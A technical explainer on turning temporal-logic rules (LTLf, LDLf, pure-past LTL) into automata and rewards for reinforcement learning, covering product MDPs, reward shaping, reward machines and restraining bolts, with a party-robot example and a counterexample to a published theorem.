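The translation in De Giacomo and Vardi's synthesis paper first builds a nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA). An NFA can have several next states for the same step, and it accepts a trace if at least one sequence of choices ends in an accepting state. In this translation, each state of the NFA is a set of formulas that the rest of the trace must satisfy.

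For "exactly one drink", the translation starts from the LTLf formula of the previous section, which has three relevant parts:

- E is ◇*served*, "a delivery now or later".
- N is □¬*served*, "no delivery from now on".
- A is □(*served* → ●N), "after any delivery, no more deliveries".

The whole rule is E ∧ A. Depending on what happens at a step, each part is satisfied, fails, or passes a requirement on to the next step:

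| Part | No drink, more steps follow | Drink, more steps follow | No drink at last step | Drink at last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | E | satisfied | fails | satisfied |
| N | N | fails | satisfied | fails |
| A | A | N and A | satisfied | satisfied |

The NFA reads only the fluents, which do not show whether a step is the last. It therefore allows for both cases and has an extra accepting state, "ended", with no outgoing transitions.

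From the start state {E, A}, a step without a drink leads back to {E, A} and cannot lead to "ended", because E would fail. A delivery leads to {N, A} if more steps follow and to "ended" if none do. From {N, A}, a step without a drink leads to {N, A} or to "ended". A delivery leads to no state because N fails.

The next stage, determinisation, removes the choices by tracking all of them at once. Each DFA state is a set of NFA states, and it accepts if the set contains "ended". The DFA starts in the set containing only {E, A} and stays there until a delivery, which leads to the set containing both {N, A} and "ended". Further steps without a delivery leave this set unchanged. A second delivery leads to the empty set, which the DFA never leaves. These three sets correspond to the states "none", "one" and "two or more" that a person could have drawn by hand.

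Minimisation then merges states that lead to the same verdict on every continuation. The algorithm first separates accepting states from rejecting ones, then splits any group whose states move to different groups on the same step. Here it keeps all three states, because a delivery moves "none" to "one" but leaves "two or more" unchanged.

### Two exponentials

The number of subformulas grows linearly with the length of the formula. Each NFA state is a set of subformulas, so k subformulas allow up to 2ᵏ NFA states. Each DFA state is a set of NFA states, so the DFA can have up to 2^(2ᵏ) states.

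Some rules need a doubly exponential DFA. Suppose the party has a raffle where each ticket number has b binary digits. The host reads tickets aloud, one digit per step, and reads the winning number at the end. The rule is that the winning number must match a ticket read earlier. An LTLf formula can express this by stating that some earlier ticket agrees with the winning number in every digit, and its length grows only polynomially with b.

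An NFA can select one ticket as the candidate and store its number, which takes on the order of 2ᵇ states. A DFA has to allow for every possible winner, so its state must record the set of numbers read so far. There are 8 numbers and 256 such sets when b = 3, and 32 numbers and about 4.3 billion sets when b = 5.

The DFA for the drinks-and-snacks rule grows more slowly, but it still has more than a million states for ten guests. A better translator cannot reduce that number, because the smallest DFA for a rule is unique. The designer can instead write a separate "exactly one" formula for each guest and item, which gives 20 automata with three states each. These are easy to build and store, but running them together still allows 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) combinations of states.

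### Translation in practice

The worst case is uncommon. Determinising automata on finite words often produces a DFA about the same size as the NFA, and translators are designed to keep every intermediate result small.

De Giacomo and Favorito build DFAs for the smallest subformulas first, then combine them according to the operators that join them, minimising after every combination. For "not", they exchange accepting and rejecting states. For "and", they run two automata in parallel. For "exactly one drink", they combine a two-state automaton for "at least one" with a three-state automaton for "at most one". This gives six pairs of states, but a trace can reach only three.

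Repetition takes the most computation to translate because it introduces nondeterminism that the translator must remove before continuing. Each nested repetition can add another exponential, so no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the intermediate work. The minimal DFA is still at most doubly exponential in size, whichever method produces it.

De Giacomo and Favorito's tool, Lydia, was the first scalable translator to cover all of LDLf. They tested it on 24 formulas that describe the game of Nim, with a limit of 300 seconds per formula. Lydia built the DFA for 19 of them. Lisa, which splits a formula only at its outermost "and", built 16, and an approach that first translates the formula into first-order logic built one. In another set of benchmarks, which describe binary counters, Lydia ran out of memory on the largest, while Lisa succeeded. Minimising every part therefore helps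 on many formulas but does not prevent state explosion.

The number of possible steps is a separate difficulty. With p fluents there are 2ᵖ combinations of true and false, and a plain table needs an entry for each one in every state. Duret-Lutz, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Engineering an LTLf Synthesis Tool* that this exponential growth always occurs, whereas the doubly exponential number of states arises only in the worst case. They store the transitions as decision diagrams, as Lydia does. A diagram tests one fluent at a time, skips fluents that make no difference, and shares identical branches between states. The documentation of Spot's *ltlf2dfa*, a current translator, gives an example with four fluents and three states, where a table would need 48 entries but the shared diagram has 12 nodes.

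Duret-Lutz and colleagues also avoid building unnecessary states. Their synthesis tool, *ltlfsynt*, decides whether a controller can satisfy a formula whatever its environment does. It builds the automaton during the search and stops as soon as it finds an answer. On specifications from the annual synthesis competition, with limits of 15 minutes and 4 GB of memory, it solved more cases than any of seven other tools, even without simplifying the specifications first. It then ranked first among LTLf tools in the 2025 competition. The seven-tool comparison measured how quickly each tool could decide whether a suitable controller exists, not translation alone. Stopping early does not help a user who needs the complete DFA, but one who only monitors episodes can also avoid unnecessary work by computing each automaton state when a trace first reaches it.

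*Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) uses Spot for its translation, and *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) adapts *ltlfsynt* to controllers that cannot observe everything. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) translates standard LTL formulas into LTLf+, which lets software minimise all the intermediate DFAs, as it does for LTLf. This translation takes linear time once a formula is in a certain normal form, but reaching that form can make the formula exponentially longer.

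### Stating a rule about the past

Pure-past LTL (PPLTL), which looks back from the last step, avoids one of the two exponential blowups. Its formula for "exactly one drink", O *served* ∧ ¬O(*served* ∧ Y O *served*), requires that the robot has made one delivery and no more.

Two bits are enough to check this formula. One records whether the robot has made a delivery, and the other whether it has made a second. At each delivery, the second bit becomes true if the first was already true, and then the first becomes true. The bits start at 00, change to 10 at the first delivery and to 11 at the second, and never take the value 01. These are the same three states as before, but this construction involves no choices and no sets of sets.

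The method works for any past formula because the formula's truth at one step depends only on the current fluents and on the truth of its subformulas at the previous step, both of which are already known. With k subformulas, the automaton needs at most k bits, or 2ᵏ states. De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, in *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, prove a singly exponential bound for PPLTL and for pure-past LDL, which adds regular expressions that run backwards through the trace. They conclude that reinforcement learning with rewards in these logics gains the same exponential improvement.

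PPLTL can express the same rules as LTLf, and pure-past LDL the same rules as LDLf. Software can therefore convert a rule written in LTLf to PPLTL before building the automaton, but the best known conversion can make the formula triply exponentially longer. Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2024), in *Succinctness issues for LTLf and safety and cosafety fragments of LTL*, prove that converting in either direction must make some formulas exponentially longer, so neither logic is always more compact.

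The raffle illustrates both cases. The DFA for its rule needs 2 to the power 2ᵇ states, while the DFA for a past formula has at most singly exponentially many states in the formula's length. Any past formula for the rule must therefore have length at least on the order of 2ᵇ, although a short LTLf formula exists. If the host announces the winning number before reading the tickets, a short past formula can compare each ticket with that number, but every LTLf formula for the rule is exponentially long. The DFA is also much smaller, because it has to store only one number.

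Which logic to use thus depends on the rule. Permissions usually concern the past, as in "enter the archive only after getting permission". De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues use the example of buying a new ticket before every bus ride. The PPLTL formula requires that at each ride, the passenger has bought a ticket and has not taken a bus since. Their LTLf version is longer and contains a strong next, so it rejects a trace that ends with a ride even if the passenger has a valid ticket. A weak next would fix this. Past conditions are also convenient for deciding which actions to forbid, because their truth is known before the agent acts.

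Obligations are more natural to state in the future form. In PPLTL, "every request is met by a delivery at the same step or later" becomes "no request is still outstanding", evaluated at the end of the trace. The past version is just as short, but it describes how the evening should end, so the reader must work out what the robot should do after a request.

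## How a formula becomes a reward

A DFA only accepts or rejects a trace, but a reinforcement learning agent needs a numerical reward after every action. The designer therefore attaches a reward to each formula and lets the agent observe the automaton's current state as well as its own state. The original theory assumes that the agent can also observe every fluent, including *served*. Later work on restraining bolts dropped this assumption.

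### Decision processes with non-Markovian rewards

A non-Markovian reward decision process (NMRDP) has the states, actions and transition probabilities of an MDP, but its reward function takes the whole history as input. Fahiem Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove introduced the model in 1996. If hᵢ is the history up to and including step i, the return is

R(h₁) + γR(h₂) + γ²R(h₃) + …

A designer cannot list a reward for every history, because there are infinitely many. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove instead used a finite set of pairs (φ₁, r₁), …, (φₘ, rₘ), each with a formula and a number. At every step the agent receives rᵢ for each formula φᵢ that is true of the trace so far, and R(h) is the sum of these rewards.

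They wrote their formulas in a temporal logic that refers to the past. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) reviews the kinds of behaviour that such formulas can reward. In the PPLTL notation above, the pair (O *served*, 1) gives a reward of 1 at every step from the first delivery onwards, while (*served* ∧ ¬Y O *served*, 1) gives a reward of 1 only at the first delivery. Adding the pair (*served* ∧ Y O *served*, −1) to the latter subtracts 1 at each later delivery, which is the scheme of the host who counts drinks.

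Brafman and colleagues moved the same scheme to LDLf in 2018. LDLf can express rules that the past logic cannot, such as rules about even numbers, and it makes some others much shorter. In one of their examples, a physician should repeatedly check a patient and then update the record, uploading the records occasionally and always at the end. In LDLf this is ⟨((*check*; *update*)\*; *upload*)\*⟩*end*, while their LTLf version needs five separate conditions.

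### The product MDP

The standard way to solve an NMRDP is to turn it into an ordinary MDP with a larger state. For each formula φᵢ, software builds a minimal DFA. The product MDP then has these parts:

- A state (s, q₁, …, qₘ) consists of a state s of the original process and the current state of each automaton.
- The actions are those of the original process.
- An action a leads from (s, q₁, …, qₘ) to (s′, q′₁, …, q′ₘ) with the original probability of moving from s to s′, provided that each q′ᵢ is the state its automaton enters from qᵢ on reading s′. Otherwise the probability is 0.
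- The reward for the step is the sum of rᵢ over all automata that are in an accepting state after it.

In De Giacomo and colleagues' 2019 version, the automata read the state that an action leads to. In Brafman and colleagues' version, they read the action and the state in which it was taken, so the reward for a condition that the action brings about comes one step later. Each version is consistent, but mixing them shifts rewards by a step.

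For the party robot, the product distinguishes two situations that the robot's own state could not. When the robot stands at the table with a drink in its gripper, the product state is either (s, none) or (s, one). Delivering from (s, none) moves the automaton to "one" and gives a reward of 1. Delivering from (s, one) moves it to "two or more" and gives no reward. The reward now depends only on the latest step, and the Q-table has a separate row for each situation. If the robot has 1,000 states, the product has 3,000.

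A learning program can run the automaton alongside the environment, append the automaton state to each observation and apply Q-learning as usual, without constructing the product in advance.

### Why the best policies carry over

Brafman and colleagues prove that the NMRDP and its product MDP are equivalent. Each automaton is deterministic and starts in a fixed state, so every history of the original process corresponds to exactly one history of the product. Under the same actions, the two histories have the same probability and the same reward at every step.

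Policies for the NMRDP and the product also correspond. An agent in the NMRDP can follow any policy for the product by running the automata on its history and taking the action prescribed for the resulting state. Conversely, any policy for the NMRDP also works in the product, even if it uses the entire history, because a history of the product contains the original one. Corresponding policies generate the same traces with the same probabilities, so they have the same expected return. An optimal policy for the product is therefore also optimal when followed in the NMRDP, because any better policy for the NMRDP would have an equally good counterpart in the product.

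The theorem also limits how much an agent needs to remember. Because a discounted MDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, an NMRDP with these rewards has one that depends only on the current state and the automaton states. The theorem does not cover how long an agent will take to learn such a policy.

### Minimality and compositionality

Most methods for solving MDPs slow down as the number of states grows, so Brafman and colleagues emphasise two properties of their construction. It is compositional, because adding a formula adds one automaton and leaves the others unchanged. It is also minimal if each DFA is minimal, meaning that no two combinations of automaton states can be merged. They prove this by showing that for any two different combinations, some continuation of the trace makes one of the automata accept from one and reject from the other.

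The agent does not necessarily need every combination. As with the automata for "at least one" and "at most one" in the previous section, some combinations may be unreachable, and software can avoid building those by generating states forward from the start. Brafman and colleagues favour minimising the automata before generating the combined states, since formulas are usually much smaller than the decision process.

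The proof also keeps a separate automaton for each formula, even when only the total reward matters. For example, if the agent receives a reward of 1 when the number of drinks is even and 1 when it is odd, it receives 1 at every step whatever it does, so no memory is needed. The product of the automata still distinguishes even from odd, because a different automaton accepts in each case. De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers*, merge the automata into a single transducer, an automaton that outputs rewards, and report that this can save up to an exponential number of states.

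Knowledge of the environment can reduce the number of states further. Thiébaux and colleagues give an example with four states and a reward for "*q* is true now and *p* was true two steps ago". If *p* becomes true while *q* is false, nothing changes after that, so the reward is unreachable and tracking the history is pointless. The simpler of two translations by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove produces eight states for this problem. The other examines the environment first and produces six. Building an automaton from the formula alone cannot achieve this reduction, and neither can a learner that starts without the transition probabilities.

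### Paying at every step or at the end

Under the definition above, a formula pays at every step at which it is true of the trace so far. Suppose "exactly one drink" carries a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the robot serves one drink at step 1 of a five-step episode. The formula is true after each of the five steps, so the return is

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561 ≈ 4.10

A designer who meant to reward the evening as a whole would want a single payment after step 5, which is worth 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 at the start. The two payment rules can also rank the same evenings differently:

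| Deliveries in the five steps | Return if the formula pays at every step | Return if it pays at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 only | 4.10 | 0.66 |
| Step 4 only | 1.39 | 0.66 |
| Steps 1 and 3 | 1.90 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

If the robot is rewarded at every step, an evening with two drinks yields more reward than an evening with one late drink, although only the second follows the rule. This is because the robot keeps the 1.90 it collected before breaking the rule. Rewarding every step also favours longer episodes, since each extra step in the accepting state adds more reward. Rewarding the robot only at the end avoids these problems, but gives it no incentive to serve the drink early.

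De Giacomo and colleagues give a single reward at the end of the episode by using a special fluent, *Done*, which is true when the episode reaches its final configuration. The designer replaces φ with φ ∧ ◇*Done*, which is false on every earlier prefix of the trace. Brafman and colleagues had proposed a similar method, in which an extra action, *stop*, makes *done* true and leaves no further actions available. They do not discount the reward when using this method, so one drink would earn 1 instead of 0.66. Brafman and colleagues write the new formula as *done* ∧ φ, but it needs the ◇ ("eventually") because a fluent on its own in LTLf and LDLf refers to the first step of the trace.

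Ending the episode as soon as the formula is true also limits the agent to one reward for satisfying it. De Giacomo and colleagues did this in their experiments. It suits tasks that are complete at that moment, but for "exactly one drink" the episode would end at the first delivery, before the robot could serve a second.

Alternatively, the designer can write the limit into the formula. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that brings coffee to an office. Its formula includes the condition that, after getting the coffee, the robot is at the office only at the last step of the trace. The formula is true when the robot first arrives with the coffee and false if it stays there, so it gives the reward once and without delay. For the drinks rule, a formula of this kind would reward the first delivery, but discouraging the second would require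 another formula with a negative reward.

### Reward shaping over automaton states

A single reward at the end gives the agent little to learn from. If the hosts want ten guests to get one drink and one snack each, a robot exploring at random may never complete all 20 deliveries, and until it does, its reward is 0 in every episode. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards for progress.

Arbitrary bonuses can change which policy is best. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one kind never does. The designer assigns each state a number Φ, its potential, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. Camacho, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL*, let the potential depend on the automaton state. If the automaton passes through q₀, q₁, …, q_T, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

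(γΦ(q₁) − Φ(q₀)) + γ(γΦ(q₂) − Φ(q₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(q_T) − Φ(q₀)

All the intermediate terms cancel. Camacho and colleagues also subtract the remaining potential when the episode ends, which removes the q_T term. This leaves only −Φ(q₀), which is the same for every policy because q₀ is the fixed start state.

Their example is a care robot that receives a reward of 100 if its patient takes medicine after eating lunch. The potentials are 0 at the start, 50 after lunch and 100 after the medicine. Without discounting, the robot gains 50 when the patient eats lunch and another 50 when the patient takes the medicine, then loses 100 at the end. If the patient eats but never takes the medicine, the robot gains 50 and loses it at the end. In both cases the gains and losses cancel, so the robot gets feedback earlier but its total reward is unchanged.

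Adding a formula's reward is a different operation, because it is meant to change the best policy. Suppose the party robot earns 1 per delivery, has time for three, and does not discount. The designer can either give the automaton state "one" a potential of 5 and the others 0, or pay 5 at the end if "exactly one drink" is true:

| Reward | One delivery | Three deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries only | 1 | 3 |
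| Deliveries and shaping | 1 + 5 − 5 = 1 | 3 + 5 − 5 = 3 |
| Deliveries and the formula's reward | 1 + 5 = 6 | 3 |

The formula's reward changes the robot's best policy from serving three drinks to serving one, whereas potential-based shaping leaves it at three. Shaping therefore cannot make an agent follow a rule that its rewards do not already favour, but it can help the agent learn once the formula's reward is in place.

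The potentials can also be computed automatically. In 2019, Camacho and colleagues treated the automaton and its rewards as a small MDP in which the agent can choose any transition, computed the value of each state, and used the negative of that value as the potential. In their coffee example, the robot must also avoid stepping on decorations. With γ = 0.9, the potential is −0.9 before the robot has the coffee, −1 once it has it, and 0 after the task ends in success or failure. The shaping rewards then have the same discounted sum, 0.9, whatever the robot does. Breaking a decoration at the first step brings 0.9 immediately, and waiting forever brings 0.09 per step. Getting the coffee at the first step brings 0, and delivering it at the second brings 1, which is discounted to 0.9. Only the task's own reward of 1 for the delivery makes any difference. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020),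 in *Reward Machines*, point out that the designer cannot remove the odd-looking reward for breaking a decoration by giving failure a worse potential than success, because the theorem requires the same potential for all endings.

Shaping had a large effect in tests with planning programs, which know the transition probabilities. In one problem from the 2018 paper by Camacho and colleagues, a planner must pass four years of courses, four per year, without taking any before its prerequisites. The reward comes only when every course is complete. None of five planner configurations succeeded in any of 30 runs without shaping, but all five succeeded in every run with potentials that rose with each course passed.

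Shaping does not always speed up learning. In the 2019 experiments, it did so in two grid worlds with tabular Q-learning, but not in a continuous environment with neural networks. Toro Icarte and colleagues found a similar pattern, and in one continuous test shaping made every method worse. The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, but it does not guarantee that an agent will find them sooner.

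De Giacomo and colleagues also used "a kind of reward shaping" in their restraining-bolt experiments, but they did not give the formula, so it is unclear whether the guarantee applies to their version. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) address sparse rewards differently in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*. They use a quantitative version of LTLf, in which a formula has a numerical value instead of being true or false, and build monitors that turn these values into frequent rewards during the episode.

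### Reward machines

With a reward machine, the designer can skip the formula and write the automaton directly, with rewards attached. In the simple form that Toro Icarte and colleagues describe, the machine reads the true fluents at each step, moves to its next state and outputs a number. Because this number is attached to the transition, a reward machine can have fewer states than the corresponding DFA. To reward "exactly one drink" at the end, it needs only the usual three states and an output of 1 whenever it moves to "one" or stays there at a step where *Done* is true. The minimal DFA for the formula with ◇*Done* has five states, because it must also record whether *Done* has occurred. Designers can still start from formulas, since Camacho and colleagues proved in 2019 that translating each formula into a DFA and combining the DFAs gives a reward machine with the same rewards.

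If the learner has the whole machine, not only its current state, it can learn more from each action. When the robot delivers a drink in the state "none", the learner can also compute what the same delivery would have earned in "one" and "two or more", and update all three entries of its table. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested this on a simulated running robot that earned a reward for each lap between two points. With the extra updates, the robot completed about nine laps per 1,000-step episode by the end of training. A standard algorithm on the plain product did no better than random, even after 30 million steps.

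Recent work still uses reward machines, and some of it tries to reduce what the designer must supply. Several methods learn the machine from experience, although *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes earlier ones as fragile when rewards are noisy. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) introduces machines that do not need a labelling function. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) studies exploration by agents that have to learn what to remember. It also uses the machine's state as a perfect memory in place of a learned one, adding it to the agent's observations to make the task Markovian.

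## The restraining bolt and the features the agent does not perceive

The product MDP gives the party robot a memory, but its automata read the robot's state, which includes neither people's ages nor the contents of their glasses. A designer could add sensors to the robot and extend its state with their readings. In their 2019 paper, De Giacomo and colleagues instead left the robot's state unchanged and gave the extra sensors to a separate component, the restraining bolt, which evaluates the formulas.

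### Two feature extractors on one world

A feature, in their definition, is a function from states of the world to values such as numbers or truth values. One set of features makes up the agent's state s, and another makes up the bolt's fluent configuration ℓ. A restraining bolt is a pair

RB = (L, {(φ₁, r₁), …, (φₘ, rₘ)})

where L is the set of possible fluent configurations, each φᵢ is an LTLf or LDLf formula over the fluents, and rᵢ is the reward for satisfying it. The agent is an ordinary learner with its own states, actions and task reward. One step of learning runs as follows:

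1. The agent takes an action, and the world changes.
2. The agent's feature extractor computes its new state s′, and the agent receives its task reward.
3. The bolt's feature extractor computes the new fluent configuration ℓ′.
4. The bolt reads ℓ′ and moves the automaton of each formula to its next state.
5. The bolt sends the agent the new automaton states, together with the sum of the rewards rᵢ for all formulas that are true of the trace so far.

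The agent adds the two rewards and learns a policy over its own state and the automaton states. It receives neither the fluents nor the formulas. An earlier version of the work, *Reinforcement Learning for LTLf/LDLf Goals* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018), encodes all the automaton states as a single integer, so the agent has to find out by trial and error which values lead to reward.

Rewards alone would not be enough, because the robot could not tell the first drink from the second. It still needs the automaton states after training, because its policy takes them as input, so the bolt's sensors must be present at the real party as well as in the laboratory.

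De Giacomo and colleagues note that the automaton states do not reveal the fluents. This is true of the complete configuration, but each change of state narrows it down. A move from "none" to "one" reveals that *served* was true at that step. If the automaton for "no alcohol to minors" enters its failure state just after the robot hands someone a beer, the robot can infer that the guest is a minor, but it has already broken the rule. If it hands over juice, the automaton's state does not change, and the robot learns nothing about the guest's age.

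The only information the bolt needs about the agent is the order of magnitude of its task rewards, so that the bolt's own rewards are on a suitable scale. The paper leaves aside how to choose that scale. The bolt does not use the agent's state, its learning algorithm or any model of how actions affect the world.

This loose connection lets designers attach one bolt to different agents, or different bolts to one agent. The agent can also be simpler. In the 2018 paper's example, a robotic paddle in the video game Breakout perceives the ball but not the bricks. Without the bolt, it might need laser distance sensors instead of a cheap depth camera to follow a rule about the order of the bricks. Leaving the bricks out also gives the learner fewer states to explore. In 2024, De Giacomo, Favorito and Patrizi described the arrangement more generally as two traces of the same process. The agent observes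 a fine-grained trace of features, and a monitor uses a coarser trace of fluents to reward the agent.

### The reduction to an ordinary MDP

The agent's problem is to maximise the expected sum of both kinds of reward. It may base each action on the whole history of automaton states and agent states, but not on the fluents. The main result of the 2019 paper, Theorem 6, is that the agent can solve this problem by learning an optimal policy for an MDP whose states are just the current pairs (q, s), where q combines the states of all the automata and s is the agent's state.

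1. *Join the two descriptions.* The authors assume that the pair (s, ℓ) and the action determine the probabilities of the next pair (s′, ℓ′). They regard this as a loose assumption, because a designer can add fluents to L until it holds.
2. *Turn every reward into a formula.* The bolt's rewards already have formulas. The task reward for moving from s to s′ by action a gets the formula ◇(s ∧ a ∧ ○(*last* ∧ s′)), which is true exactly when that transition was the latest one. The result is an NMRDP over pairs (s, ℓ), in which the agent may use ℓ only through the automaton states.
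3. *Build the product.* The equivalence theorem of Brafman and colleagues turns the NMRDP into an MDP with states (q, s, ℓ). The task-reward formulas need no automata of their own, because each one concerns only the latest step. Here the authors also restrict the agent to policies that use the current q and s but not earlier ones, and they state that this restriction loses nothing.
4. *Drop the fluents.* The authors argue that the value of (q, s, ℓ) is the same for every ℓ. The agent can then treat (q, s) as the state of an MDP, with transition probabilities averaged over the fluents.

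The last step uses the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of its possible successors. If a is the action that the policy chooses in (q, s), then

v(q, s, ℓ) = Σ P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) [ R(q, s, a, q′, s′) + γ v(q′, s′, ℓ′) ]

where the sum runs over all q′, s′ and ℓ′. The reward R does not depend on ℓ, since the bolt pays according to the automaton states and the task pays according to the agent's state. On the right-hand side, ℓ therefore occurs only in the condition of the probability. The authors observe that q′ can be computed from q and ℓ′ without ℓ, and conclude that

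P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) = P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, a)

If this equality holds, the right-hand side is the same for every ℓ, so v does not depend on ℓ. Summing over ℓ′ then gives the Bellman equation of the smaller MDP.

### A missing premise

The next automaton state does depend only on q and ℓ′, but ℓ′ may itself depend on ℓ. For example, a guest who is a minor at one step is still a minor at the next. The equality therefore requires a further premise, which the paper does not state, that the current fluents add nothing to the prediction of what comes next once the automaton state, agent state and action are given.

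A one-step example, which is not in the paper, shows what can happen without this premise. A guest arrives who is a minor with probability 1/2, and the robot cannot tell whether the guest is a minor. It serves either alcohol, for a task reward of 1, or juice, for a task reward of 0. The episode then ends, and the bolt gives a reward of r if no minor has received alcohol. There is no discounting.

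| Bolt's reward and robot's choice | Guest is an adult | Guest is a minor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1, alcohol | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| r = 1, juice | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| r = 4, alcohol | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| r = 4, juice | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| r = 4, alcohol for adults and juice for minors | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

With r = 1, the best policy for a robot that cannot see ages is to serve alcohol. This policy has value 2 with an adult and 1 with a minor, even though q and s are the same in both cases, so its value depends on a hidden fluent. The equality of probabilities also fails, because serving alcohol leads to the failure state with probability 1 for a minor and 0 for an adult, while the right-hand side is 1/2 for both.

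With r = 4, the robot serves juice and earns 4. A robot that saw the guest's age would average 4.5, so hiding the age lowers the average by 0.5 per guest. De Giacomo and colleagues acknowledge this kind of loss in their 2018 paper, writing that restricting the agent may discard better policies that depend on the fluents, but that using those policies would mean changing the agent.

The bolt must also offer a larger reward r when the robot can't see guests' ages. A robot that sees ages gives minors juice once r exceeds 1. If it can't see them and half the guests are minors, it earns an average of 1 + r/2 from serving alcohol and r from serving juice, so it serves juice only if r exceeds 2. If one guest in 20 is a minor, r has to exceed 20, and the robot then serves juice to everyone.

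The proof of Theorem 6 fails in this example, but its conclusion still holds because the robot has no further information that would let it do better than the best policy over (q, s). In a slightly longer version of the example, the conclusion fails too. Suppose adults enter through the front door and minors through the garden door. The robot's state includes people's locations, so it sees which door the guest uses. One step later, the guest is sitting at the table and the robot has to choose a drink. The automaton state and the robot's state are then the same for adults and minors.

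With r = 4, the best policy that uses only the current pair (q, s) serves juice and earns 4. A policy that remembers the door serves alcohol to adults and juice to minors, and averages 4.5. This policy uses only the robot's own past states, so it is a valid solution under the paper's definition, which allows actions to depend on the whole sequence. The optimal policy for the smaller MDP is therefore not optimal for the original problem, and Theorem 6 is false without the additional premise. The error is the assumption in step 3 that the agent can ignore earlier states without loss.

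The averaged transition probabilities may even depend on the robot's policy, which is impossible in an MDP. Suppose that the robot serves the same guest twice in an evening and its own state looks the same both times. The first alcoholic drink breaks the rule with probability 1/2. If the automaton has not failed afterwards, the guest must be an adult, so a second alcoholic drink is safe. A robot that always serves alcohol makes an average of 1.5 deliveries per evening before any failure has occurred, and 0.5 of them cause one, so the failure rate is 1/3. A robot that usually serves juice and only occasionally alcohol finds a rate of about 1/2 for serving alcohol in the same pair (q, s).

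Adding fluents to L makes it easier to satisfy the assumption in the first step of the proof, that (s, ℓ) determines the next probabilities. But the agent cannot see these fluents, so each one that affects the future makes it harder to justify dropping ℓ in the last step.

### When the premise holds

The theorem holds if the current fluents do not help predict the next automaton state and agent state. In the party example, "exactly one drink" meets this condition because whether *served* becomes true at the next step depends on the robot's position, gripper and action. Once the automaton has counted a delivery, the fluent that recorded it is no longer needed.

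The condition also holds if the agent's state determines the hidden fluents. If the only minor sits at the same table in every episode, the robot can learn not to bring alcohol to that table without perceiving anyone's age. This policy depends on the seating plan, so the robot will break the rule if the minor swaps tables with another guest.

A designer can sometimes restore the premise by adding a formula with zero reward. Let *minor* be true when the guest at the robot's table is a minor. The formula ◇(*last* ∧ *minor*) is true of the trace so far exactly when *minor* is true at the latest step, and its automaton has two states. If the bolt includes this formula with r = 0, the robot can determine from the automaton state whether the guest is a minor before it chooses a drink. In the example with the two doors, the robot can then earn 4.5 without remembering anything. But the agent then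 receives a fact that the designer had kept out of its state.

Work on reward machines has a precise condition for when a machine's state is a sufficient memory. *Learning Reward Machines*, a 2021 paper on partially observable environments, calls a machine perfect if, for every history that any policy can produce,

P(next observation, reward | whole history) = P(next observation, reward | current observation, machine state, action)

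The paper proves that an optimal policy over observations and the states of a perfect machine is also optimal for the original problem. The condition for a perfect machine refers only to what the agent has observed, so it is weaker than the equality in the proof of Theorem 6. For a bolt, the corresponding prediction must also cover the next automaton state. The one-step example meets this condition because the robot has no earlier observation that bears on the guest's age. The door example does not, because the door predicts whether serving alcohol will lead to failure.

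The paper's example has three rooms connected by a hallway. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in the green or the blue room, and the agent earns 1 for eating it. The agent sees only the room it is in. A machine with a single state can compute the reward, since it only has to output 1 whenever the agent eats a cookie, but it doesn't help the agent find one. The perfect machine has four states: no cookie, a cookie in either room, a cookie in the green room, and a cookie in the blue room. If the agent finds the blue room empty, the machine moves to the state for a cookie in the green room.

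The minimal DFA of a formula has the same limitation as the one-state machine. It records exactly what is needed to decide whether a trace satisfies the formula, but the agent may need to remember other things to act well. *Learning Reward Machines* proves that a perfect machine exists if the agent can reach only finitely many belief states, meaning probability distributions over the hidden state. This does not imply that the automaton of a particular formula is a perfect machine.

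The same issue affects the extra updates that reward machines allow, where the learner uses one action to update its estimates for every machine state. When some information is hidden, an experience may be possible in one machine state and impossible in another. For example, an agent cannot find a cookie in the green room while the machine is in the state for a cookie in the blue room, so using a green-room find to update the estimates for that state would bias them.

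Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, examined whether it matters that an agent cannot see the true labels. Their agent does not observe the machine's state either. They prove that if the agent observes the full state of the environment, showing it the labels leaves its optimal behaviour unchanged, because it can in principle recover the same information from its history. If the agent observes only part of the state, the labels can change what is optimal. The gap between 4 and 4.5 is an instance of the second result. A restraining bolt gives its agent the automaton state, which Li and colleagues' agent lacks, but this does not close the gap when the automaton leaves out the guest's age.

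### The experiments of 2019

De Giacomo and colleagues tested restraining bolts in two games and a simulated party. In each case, the bolt used features that the agent did not perceive.

| Task | The agent observes | The bolt observes | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Position of the paddle; position and direction of the ball | Which bricks remain | Clear the columns of bricks from left to right |
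| Sapientino | Its own position and orientation on a 5 × 7 grid | The colour of the current cell; whether the robot has just beeped | Visit two or three cells of each colour, taking the colours in a fixed order |
| Cocktail Party | Its own position and orientation; locations of items and people | Each person's identity, age and items received | Serve everyone one drink and one snack, and give no alcohol to minors |

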